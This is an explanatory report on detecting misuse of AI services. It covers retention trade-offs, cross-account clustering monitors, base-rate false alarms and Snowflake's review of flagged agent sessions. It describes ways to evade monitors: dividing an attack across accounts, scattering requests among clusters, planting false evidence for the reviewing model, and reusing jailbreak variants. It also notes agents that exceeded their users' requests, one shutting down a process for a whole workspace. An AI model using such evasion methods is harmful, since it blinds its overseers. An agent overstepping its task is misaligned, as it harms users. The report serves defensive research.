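Anthropic has already lost business over this objection. In June 2026, it began requiring business customers who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, even if their contracts promised zero retention. Many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, did not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the questions. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span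 multiple requests".

#### Redaction

Removing sensitive details before a monitor reads the text can reduce the risk. Snowflake redacts access keys and user identities from its agents' traces while trying to preserve the patterns that matter for safety. OpenAI has released a model that, according to *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing*, detects and removes names, addresses, account numbers and other personal details.

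OpenAI concedes that its redaction filter can miss unusual identifiers, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, an article about contractors who rate ChatGPT conversations. The details left after redaction, such as a rare illness and a small town, can also identify someone when combined.

Filtering out names can also remove evidence. If a filter replaces every company's name with the same blank, a monitor can't detect that one account has uploaded files from nine different companies. Consistent labels such as "company A" and "company B" would preserve that pattern. A monitor that links sessions also needs a consistent label for each user, which doesn't have to be a name.

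### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's main answer is to leave the text under the customer's control and bring the monitor to it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, explains that the company's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing adds a review of related interactions, which works as follows:

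1. The customer's prompts and the model's responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. An automated system reads related interactions together and looks for signs of misuse.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The customer receives the full alert.
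4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate, and can choose to share the text to appeal or to help with an inquiry.

Even if a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

OpenAI's Aleah Houze told reporters that the system could, for example, detect when someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Axios quotes this as a case where the wider context might reveal an attack. However, people who defend networks ask both questions too, so the monitor would also need information on whether the user had permission to test the software.

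OpenAI's developer documentation now lists three arrangements for customers who would otherwise have zero retention or a similar exemption from the normal logs.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Human review by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage controlled by the customer | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on systems that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
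| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag | Yes, for flagged text |

The table omits the exception for images. OpenAI reserves the right to require either of the last two arrangements for particular customers and models, after giving written notice. It limits Safety Retention to cases where retention is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Zero retention is therefore conditional, although a customer should know when the conditions change.

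#### Whether the design answers the objection

Private Safety Processing reduces the number of people who can read a customer's text, but software still has to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses this difference and notes that neither company had explained how its software would read the data, or published an independent audit. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper, which should help explain its software. An outside audit would still be valuable, because customers can't easily confirm for themselves that only a category and a severity rating leave their systems.

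False alarms are harder to handle when the provider can't read the evidence. OpenAI has to act on a label, ask the customer for the text, or do nothing. If the suspect is one employee of a large bank, asking is sensible, since the bank has a strong reason to investigate and knows what that employee is allowed to do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* observed that the August preview gave little detail about false alarms.

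The design makes much less sense if the customer is the attacker, who would receive the full alert and could use it to learn what the monitor detects. The customer would also control the stored history, so the design needs a way to detect deleted or altered records. OpenAI reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible business customers, which need its approval for zero retention. An attacker who opens an ordinary account doesn't get these protections, and OpenAI can keep that account's logs as usual. So the privacy dispute mostly concerns established companies, where the likely culprits are rogue employees and people with stolen passwords.

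Anthropic has since moved towards a similar design. Under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers with zero-retention agreements will keep 30 days of data on their own servers or with a cloud provider, where Anthropic's automated systems will monitor it. Until the programme starts, eligible enterprise customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data, so Anthropic has no stored text from them to compare across sessions.

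## How is misuse spread over many accounts found?

An account's history is of little use if the attacker keeps opening new accounts. A monitor then has to work out which accounts belong together without knowing who opened them. Accounts also come and go in very large numbers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

In a May 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues began by building an attack that divides a harmful task among several accounts, so that each transcript resembles ordinary work. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. The divided attack could also take at least twice as many actions before the monitor reacted, enough to carry out nearly all of a break-in. The attack was also reasonably capable. Its coordinating model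 solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40% of them when a stronger model did the parts.

### Grouping requests by meaning

The defence assumes that the parts of one attack resemble each other, even in disguise, because they serve the same goal. The monitor therefore groups requests by meaning, whoever sent them, and adds up the suspicion within each group. It handles each new request as follows:

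1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre, or centroid, of every existing cluster. If the nearest centroid is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centroid shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
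4. The cluster stores the request and its score. It drops exact duplicates and sorts its entries from most to least suspicious.
5. A language model reviews the evidence across conversations, but only if the new request scored fairly high or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions. It then allows or refuses the new request.

The formula for the nearest cluster is

j\* = arg max ⟨e, cⱼ⟩, for j = 1, …, M

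where e is the vector of the new request, cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, and M is the number of clusters. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. If all vectors have length 1, the dot product is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The monitor opens a new cluster if even the highest dot product is below a set threshold.

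Here is a toy example with vectors of only two numbers. The last two columns give the dot products of two new requests with each centroid.

| Cluster | Centroid | Request A: (0.8, 0.6) | Request B: (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reports and spreadsheets | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Copying files between servers | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Web page design | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If the threshold is 0.9, request A joins the file-copying cluster. Request B is closest to the web page design cluster, but its similarity of 0.80 is below the threshold, so it starts a fourth cluster.

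Suppose five accounts each send a request that joins a new file-copying cluster. The standard monitor refuses anything that scores 0.8 or more, but all five requests score lower. The monitor calls the second model if the three highest scores in the cluster add up to at least 1.4 and at least three earlier entries scored 0.3 or more.

| Request | Score | Three highest scores so far | Sum | Second model called? |
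|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Account 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| Account 2 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.35 | 0.85 | No |
| Account 3 | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 | 1.05 | No |
| Account 4 | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 | 1.30 | No |
| Account 5 | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.50 | Yes |

The second model reads the fifth request together with the three most suspicious earlier ones, and might find that all four send customer records to the same outside server. Account 3's request was an innocent backup, and its score was too low for it to be included. This method uses the suspicion buffer from the previous section, but keeps one for a cluster of accounts instead of a single account. If the second model decides that the requests are misuse, it refuses the fifth, but the earlier uploads have already gone through.

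Brown and colleagues instruct the second model in their system to decide first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to treat matching attack steps in separate sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. They also instruct it not to refuse a request merely because the text mentions vulnerabilities or hacking exercises. Each entry has a session number but no account number. Leaving out account numbers suits a search for misuse spread over many accounts, since an attacker can change accounts at will, but it makes it harder to recognise an honest security tester who opened all the sessions under one well-established account.

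### Why clusters are cheaper to search

Comparing a new request with every past transcript takes about d × N multiplications, where d is the length of the vectors and N is the number of transcripts. Comparing it with M clusters of transcripts takes about d × M. If d is 1,000, N is a million and M is 2,000, the first method takes a billion multiplications and the second takes two million, which is 500 times fewer. Regrouping all the transcripts after each request would take far more, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of N.

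Sorting the clusters by similarity adds a little work, which Brown and colleagues include in their formula for the total work. The saving is large only when there are far fewer clusters than transcripts. The monitor's memory use also grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

The second model is much slower than these comparisons and causes most of the delay in the slowest 1% or so of traffic. People using agents could still notice the delay, because a session with 200 requests would contain about two slow ones if they were spread evenly. But slow requests are more likely to affect people whose normal work looks suspicious, such as security staff.

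### How much the clusters helped

For the main experiments, Brown and colleagues used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They inserted the attack conversations at random among harmless ones from coding agents and web assistants. They tested 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. The standard monitor and the stateful one both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025.

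| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | about 85% | 9.01% |

The last two rows probably show the practical benefit best. To catch about 85% of the attacks, the standard monitor had to interrupt twice as many harmless conversations. With 27,200 harmless conversations, the example background size given by Brown and colleagues, the difference is nearly 1,300 refusals.

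The results rest on only 50 attack tasks, because the repeats changed only the harmless traffic. With that many tasks, a recall near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The comparison between the monitors is more reliable than the individual recall estimates because both monitors faced the same attacks, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

The standard monitor caught 55 to 75% of the attacks here, though it caught the divided attack only 20% of the time in the earlier comparison. The paper does not explain the difference, but the two comparisons may have used different units, since the main experiments count a whole attack as caught after one refusal.

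#### The effect of more harmless traffic

Brown and colleagues write that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The gaps in recall do not clearly show this, since they are 6 to 12 points at ten to one and about 11 points at a hundred to one, with different false-positive rates. The change is easier to see in the stateful monitor's own results. Its best result at ten to one was 87.2% recall with 3.09% false positives, compared with 85.0% recall and 4.30% false positives at a hundred to one. The standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so the amount of other traffic should not affect it.

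A likely reason is that harmless requests with mistakenly high scores crowd the evidence in a cluster, as they do in a busy account's buffer.

Even at a hundred to one, about 1% of conversations are harmful. The real share is probably far lower for a company with millions of users, so most flags would be wrong even at these false-positive rates. The experiments don't show whether any advantage remains when harmful conversations are that rare.

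#### Detection time

At a hundred to one, the "time to detect" was 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor and 25.4 with the stateful one, a 32% reduction that roughly matches the paper's headline claim of 30% earlier detection.

However, the comparison mixes speed with recall, because Brown and colleagues score a missed attack by its full length. A monitor that misses fewer attacks therefore gets a better time even if it is no faster on the ones it catches. In this test, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of the attacks and the standard monitor 68.3%. Brown and colleagues also do not state the standard monitor's false-positive rate for this comparison.

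The paper's text calls the measure TTD₉₉, but a figure caption calls it TTD₉₀, and the paper defines neither number. If the numbers are percentiles, both measures would mostly reflect missed attacks, because each monitor missed more than 10% of attacks. The result suggests that attackers got less done overall, but it is weak evidence that the monitor reacts sooner to a given attack.

### Two months of red-teaming

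Six of the paper's authors spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again, which gave them much more information than a real attacker would have.

Earlier versions of Brown and colleagues' system had two main weaknesses. First, superficial changes to the requests could scatter one attack among neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster contained enough evidence. Brown and colleagues therefore matched each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

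The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, though it was not designed to. As in best-of-N jailbreaking, the red-teamers reused variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts, and the second model could read the variants together. The monitor flagged a larger share of requests as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the share rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

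This is encouraging, but six people attacking the same exercises for two months will repeat themselves more than unrelated criminals would. The monitor also changed during the test, so some of the improvement over time may have come from better versions of the monitor instead of more evidence.

The red-teamers also tried to mislead the second model directly by planting false evidence in the text it reads. The defence caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

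The choice of harmless traffic limits the test more than the red-teaming does. As in the single-conversation test, the monitor only had to tell hacking exercises from ordinary software work, and the policy treated all such exercises as forbidden. Requests from authorised security testers would form clusters that look much like attacks. A newer model would probably judge these cases better than GPT-4.1 mini, but it would also improve the standard monitor, so the benefit of clustering could grow or shrink.

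### Parts that do not resemble each other

Clustering can connect five similar uploads, but the parts of a divided task may be very different from one another. In the job fraud from the previous section, a request about invented employers and one about a laptop in Ohio would probably join different clusters, and the monitor might never analyze them together.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a monitor that combines dissimilar parts. Experts first list the components of each type of attack. For a phishing attack, the list might contain a copied login page, a deceptive email and a place to host the page. A language model then reads the agent's output from each session and records which components it contains, as a row of ones and zeros. The monitor combines the rows with the rule

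V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

so a component counts as present once any session has produced it. For example, if one session gives (1, 0, 0) and a later one gives (0, 1, 0), the combined inventory is (1, 1, 0), or two of the three components. The monitor flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the list. Any number of harmless sessions in between leaves it unchanged.

In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet's recall was 75.0%, against 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. Precision was about 95% for both. Isak and Dressman also tested a simpler method, which gives a language model the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. Its recall was 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions at all. The attacks covered only two harmful goals, and the method cannot detect an attack whose components nobody has listed.

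Magnet combines sessions that share a user ID, and Isak and Dressman leave attackers who use several accounts to future work. Applying the same rule to everyone's sessions would fail because the inventory keeps everything added to it. With thousands of unrelated users, it would soon contain every component of every attack. The monitor would first need another basis for grouping particular accounts.

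Misuse spread over many accounts is easier to find when the log is small enough for a monitor to read in full. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over many sessions, includes a scenario where the attacker's apparent identity changes between sessions. Only 4 of the scenario's 25 messages belong to the attack, but a monitor that reads the full log can still connect them. A company with millions of conversations a day could not have a monitor read its full log this way.

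### Clustering stored conversations with Clio

Anthropic used clusters to find coordinated accounts before Brown and colleagues built their live monitor. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that analyses large samples of stored conversations. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Another model turns the summaries into vectors, and a standard method called k-means sorts them into a chosen number of clusters. A language model then names and describes each cluster and arranges them into broader categories for human analysts.

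Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

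The spam case shows an advantage of Clio over Brown and colleagues' live monitor, which only gathers evidence from requests that look at least slightly suspicious. Requests for keywords would probably score close to zero. Clio doesn't need a suspicion score, because an analyst can notice that a cluster is unusually large or uniform. It is therefore useful for finding types of misuse that nobody has written a rule for.

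Clio is also cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for a run over 100,000 conversations in 2024, or about a twentieth of a cent each. But it analyzes conversations after they happen, and it misses rare events. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it would miss an isolated case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

Clio's measured accuracy is only weak evidence that it can find coordinated misuse. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right topic, but sorting conversations by topic is much easier than finding accounts that work together. Tamkin and colleagues report the three cases without saying how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically for being in a suspicious cluster, and authorised staff review the underlying conversations before the company acts.

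#### Privacy after Clio

Two later papers examine whether cluster summaries can reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract it from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for leaks in cluster summaries. The ordinary version of Clio has several protections, including instructions to leave out personal details, a minimum cluster size and a final check by a language model. As an example of the minimum size, *CLIOPATRA* says Clio would delete a cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

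A minimum size like that would also remove most small attacks from the results. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum and the final check, and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Privacy in these investigations depends mainly on restricting who can see the results.

### Ordinary users who look coordinated

Any monitor that looks for groups of accounts will also find innocent ones. Students with the same homework send similar questions, and a company may run the same script from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measures how much this matters for a different type of misuse, in which a rival uses thousands of accounts to collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. The study's monitors had only the text of the requests, and looked for groups of accounts whose topics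 changed together.

Khilar proves a simple limit. Suppose that a harmless group which behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of all weeks. A monitor that catches the attackers with probability β will also flag this group with probability β, which causes false alarms in at least π × β of the weeks. If the company accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

β ≤ α / π

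When harmless lookalikes appear in 10% of weeks and the limit on false alarms is 1%, the monitor can catch the attackers at most 10% of the time. As with single messages that are equally common in harmful and harmless sessions, a better model can't raise this maximum, so the company needs a different kind of evidence.

Khilar tested the monitors on 17 weeks of real chatbot conversations with simulated attackers added. The monitors caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the attackers made up 14 to 50% of the accounts, far more than is realistic. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no monitor had both useful recall and an acceptable false-alarm rate.

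In one of these larger tests, recall fell from 100% to zero as the attackers' share dropped from 20% to 0.5%. The true group of attackers would still have scored above the threshold, but the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts to score. This independently suggests that finding the group gets harder as harmless traffic grows, but it doesn't directly test Brown and colleagues' monitor, which uses a different method and looks for requests that are harmful in themselves.

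### Evidence besides the text

Companies also know where requests come from, who pays for them and when they arrive. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. A typical prompt looked harmless alone, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request details and other technical traces. In one campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing also pointed to a common operator.

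Such evidence works best when combined with the text. When Khilar's monitor started from 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96 to 100% of them. The test was favourable because the monitor was given the campaign's size, but it shows that the search is much easier once somebody has identified the first few accounts.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) links accounts in the same campaign using only the times when requests arrive and answers finish. If one program sends requests through forty accounts in turn, the accounts are busy in a regular order, whatever the requests contain. The test added simulated campaigns to three hours of real traffic. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. For four types of campaign, the AUC was at least 0.94 within 20 minutes.

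An attacker who knows about the method can avoid it by changing how the program uses the accounts. When the provider limited each account tightly and the attacker could run few requests at once, this slowed the attack by about 40%. With looser limits, it barely slowed the attack. An honest company that splits one job across several accounts leaves the same pattern as a campaign, so timing can show that accounts use the same software but not that anyone is doing harm.

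## How many false alarms does session monitoring cause?

Most of a session monitor's flags will probably be false alarms, even if the monitor seldom makes mistakes, because harmful sessions are so rare. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill would test positive, but so would about 10,000 healthy people.

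Axelsson then applied the calculation to software that looks for break-ins. He imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from an attempt.

| Break-ins detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
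| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

If ten records count as one event, the last row corresponds to 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep false alarms down to 1 in 100,000 while catching more than half of the break-ins.

A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considered how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Nobody had tested this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the best time to tackle a burglar alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

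### A million sessions

Now suppose that a company runs a million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. In general,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table keeps the recall at 90% and varies only the false-positive rate.

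| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 11,000. The monitors in the experiments described so far have much higher rates. Pramod and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of up to 10% in their main results, and Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor refused at least 1.47% of harmless conversations.

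Better recall barely improves precision. If the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate caught every harmful session, its precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise precision to about 1.8%.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real rate probably varies a lot between products. If one session in 100 were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 48%, so a test with an unrealistic mix of sessions can be very misleading.

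Small tests also can't show that a monitor's false-positive rate is low enough. By a standard rule of thumb, if a monitor flags none of *n* harmless sessions, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3 / *n*. To establish a rate below 0.009%, a company would need about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false flag. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has 583 harmless decomposition traces, so even a perfect result on them would only establish a rate below about 0.5%.

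### How errors build up over a session

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps would raise a false alarm in 18% of harmless 200-step sessions. To keep the session rate at 0.009%, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 2.2 million.

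Real errors are correlated, because whatever confuses the monitor at one step is often still there at the next. Suppose that all the errors fall on the 1% of harmless sessions that involve security work, and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the steps in those sessions. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of harmless sessions now contain a false flag, compared with 18% when errors are independent. Fewer people are affected, but each is affected much more, since almost every security session contains a false flag and the average is 20.

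A monitor can avoid this build-up by reading the finished trace once and giving one verdict per session. It then has only one chance to be wrong, but its verdict comes too late to stop any misuse. A monitor that rereads the whole trace at every step has more chances to be wrong, but its errors are likely to be strongly correlated because it reads mostly the same text each time. Its false alarms should therefore build up more slowly than they would if the checks were independent.

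Even with one verdict per session, false flags add up for someone who uses an agent every day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session, a user with 250 sessions a year has a 22% chance of at least one false flag, again assuming the errors are independent.

Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's test. If errors are independent, 55% of sessions with 200 checked calls would have at least one mistaken block. That is tolerable when a block usually leads to just one retry, but not when a flag suspends the account.

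### Adding a second review

A company can also have a slower model or a person check the flags before anything happens to the user. Suppose this second review covers the 10,089 flags from the earlier example, clears 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 81 | 500 | 14% |

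This is a large improvement, but six out of seven remaining flags are still wrong, and the monitor now misses 19 harmful sessions instead of 10. A third stage that performed equally well would leave about 73 true flags and 25 false ones, but it would probably perform worse. The harmless sessions that both earlier stages flag are the ones that look most like attacks, and a third reviewer with the same information will tend to make the same mistake.

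Waiting for more evidence costs less than acting on every signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when few users are hackers, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies instead. For agents, a company could wait for a second flagged session before it restricts an account. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, about 10% of harmless accounts with ten sessions would get at least one flag, but only 0.4% would get two or more. However, waiting doesn't help a security tester whose every session looks suspicious, and it lets an attacker be flagged once without being restricted.

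### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake reported that it had run its detector on a fixed set of internal data and that reviewers had examined 610 flagged sessions.

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

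Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be only 8%. Precision for misuse alone is lower than the table's figure, because the 21 confirmed cases include some where the agent exceeded its user's request. The confirmed cases also include blocked attempts, which would count as false alarms in some benchmarks.

Most of the 561 authorised sessions involved work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and analysis of system records. An engineer investigating why a colleague can't open a table may have an agent try several accounts to see which ones can, and an intruder looking for a way in would do the same. A defender who wants to prove that a weakness is real has to exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair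 a program or someone who wants to break into it.

Snowflake reports that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good guide to which sessions were harmful. Reviewers had to work out who had set the goal, whether the work had stayed within its permitted limits, and whether it had had any serious effect. To do this, they had to look at the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation, and the outcome. Much of this evidence is outside the trace that a session monitor reads. For example, the trace may show that an agent scanned a server but not that the server's owner had approved the scan.

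These figures measure precision, not recall. The reviewers started from sessions that the detector had flagged, so the sample excludes any misuse it missed. Snowflake warns that the figures don't represent accuracy in production. The reported precision of 3.4% is more believable because Snowflake plans to offer the detector to its customers and so has a commercial incentive to report a higher figure.

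#### The other version of the post

Snowflake's post has two versions, and the second makes the detector look much better. The second version omits the 610 sessions and describes a trial with the company's own penetration testers, which produced no alerts once the detector took their permissions into account. In another trial, on about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that looked like an attempt to map a network.

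The two versions may be consistent, since one counts flagged sessions and the other flagged people, and they may describe different stages of the detector. In the penetration testers' trial, the detector had the kind of context it seems to have lacked when it flagged the 610 sessions. In the version with the 610 sessions, Snowflake says it now wants evidence of ownership and authorisation considered before a case is escalated, which fits this explanation.

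In the more favourable version, Snowflake also reports that the detector processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags less than 0.2% of them. Even if every flag is wrong, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.2%. Combined with the 3.4% precision from the review, this would mean at most about one confirmed case per 14,500 traces. This estimate is speculative because the two figures may come from different settings, but it shows how a detector that flags very little can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

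Snowflake looked for missed cases in the trials by having three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those the detector had passed. People then examined the traces on which the models disagreed. This check is useful, but it can't find an attack that all three models overlook, and Snowflake gives no recall figure.

The version with 610 sessions also reports 98.2% accuracy for fast models. This figure means very little without knowing what share of the sessions were harmful. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

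### Who pays for false alarms

The most obvious harm of a false alarm is that it stops or slows a user's work. If an account has made many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on everything the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Giving a response a thumbs-down does not remove these checks, and new activity that looks risky can extend them.

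A false alarm can also affect the flagged user's colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organisation does not supply a separate identifier for each user. If it does supply these identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. The identifiers that help a monitor link one person's sessions therefore also protect colleagues from that person's false flags.

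Some flagged users do no security work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, collects complaints from people whose requests OpenAI's monitor had flagged while they were tidying up a user interface or working on login code, website cookies or the performance of a machine-learning model. The post relies on what users reported, so it can't show how common such errors are.

At the time, OpenAI responded to suspicious activity in Codex by sending requests to a weaker model, sometimes for the whole account. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. This would limit the damage from a false alarm but give up some of the evidence that makes account monitoring useful. The later documentation still describes both kinds of check.

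False alarms burden security staff more than anyone else, but an overall false-positive rate doesn't show this. In the earlier example, 99% of harmless sessions had no false flags, yet the monitor was practically unusable for security staff. A company should therefore measure their false-positive rate separately. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve the same detailed analysis as true positives, and Snowflake's review is an example of what such analysis can find.

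False alarms take up reviewers' time. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, in which just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve unusual behaviour. The survey covered people and ordinary software as well as agents, and it measured elapsed time rather than hours of work. But if each of the 581 flags left after the second stage took four hours of work, they would occupy one person for more than a year. A reviewer in that position will either hurry or stop taking the flags seriously, and could then dismiss the 81 real cases along with the false alarms.

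### Verified access for security professionals

Since context settles so many cases, AI companies have started to collect some of it in advance. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals who prove their identity. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI says that approved users of its GPT-5.5 model get fewer refusals for tasks such as analysing malware, but that it still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

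*OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Daybreak programme now had two tiers, with a more advanced model for the higher one. Each tier requires its own approval, which covers only a particular user or service, project and model.

Anthropic introduced three access tiers on October 6, 2026. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, and Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids. To compare the tiers, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

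| Access | Trials blocked | Attacks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unverified | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

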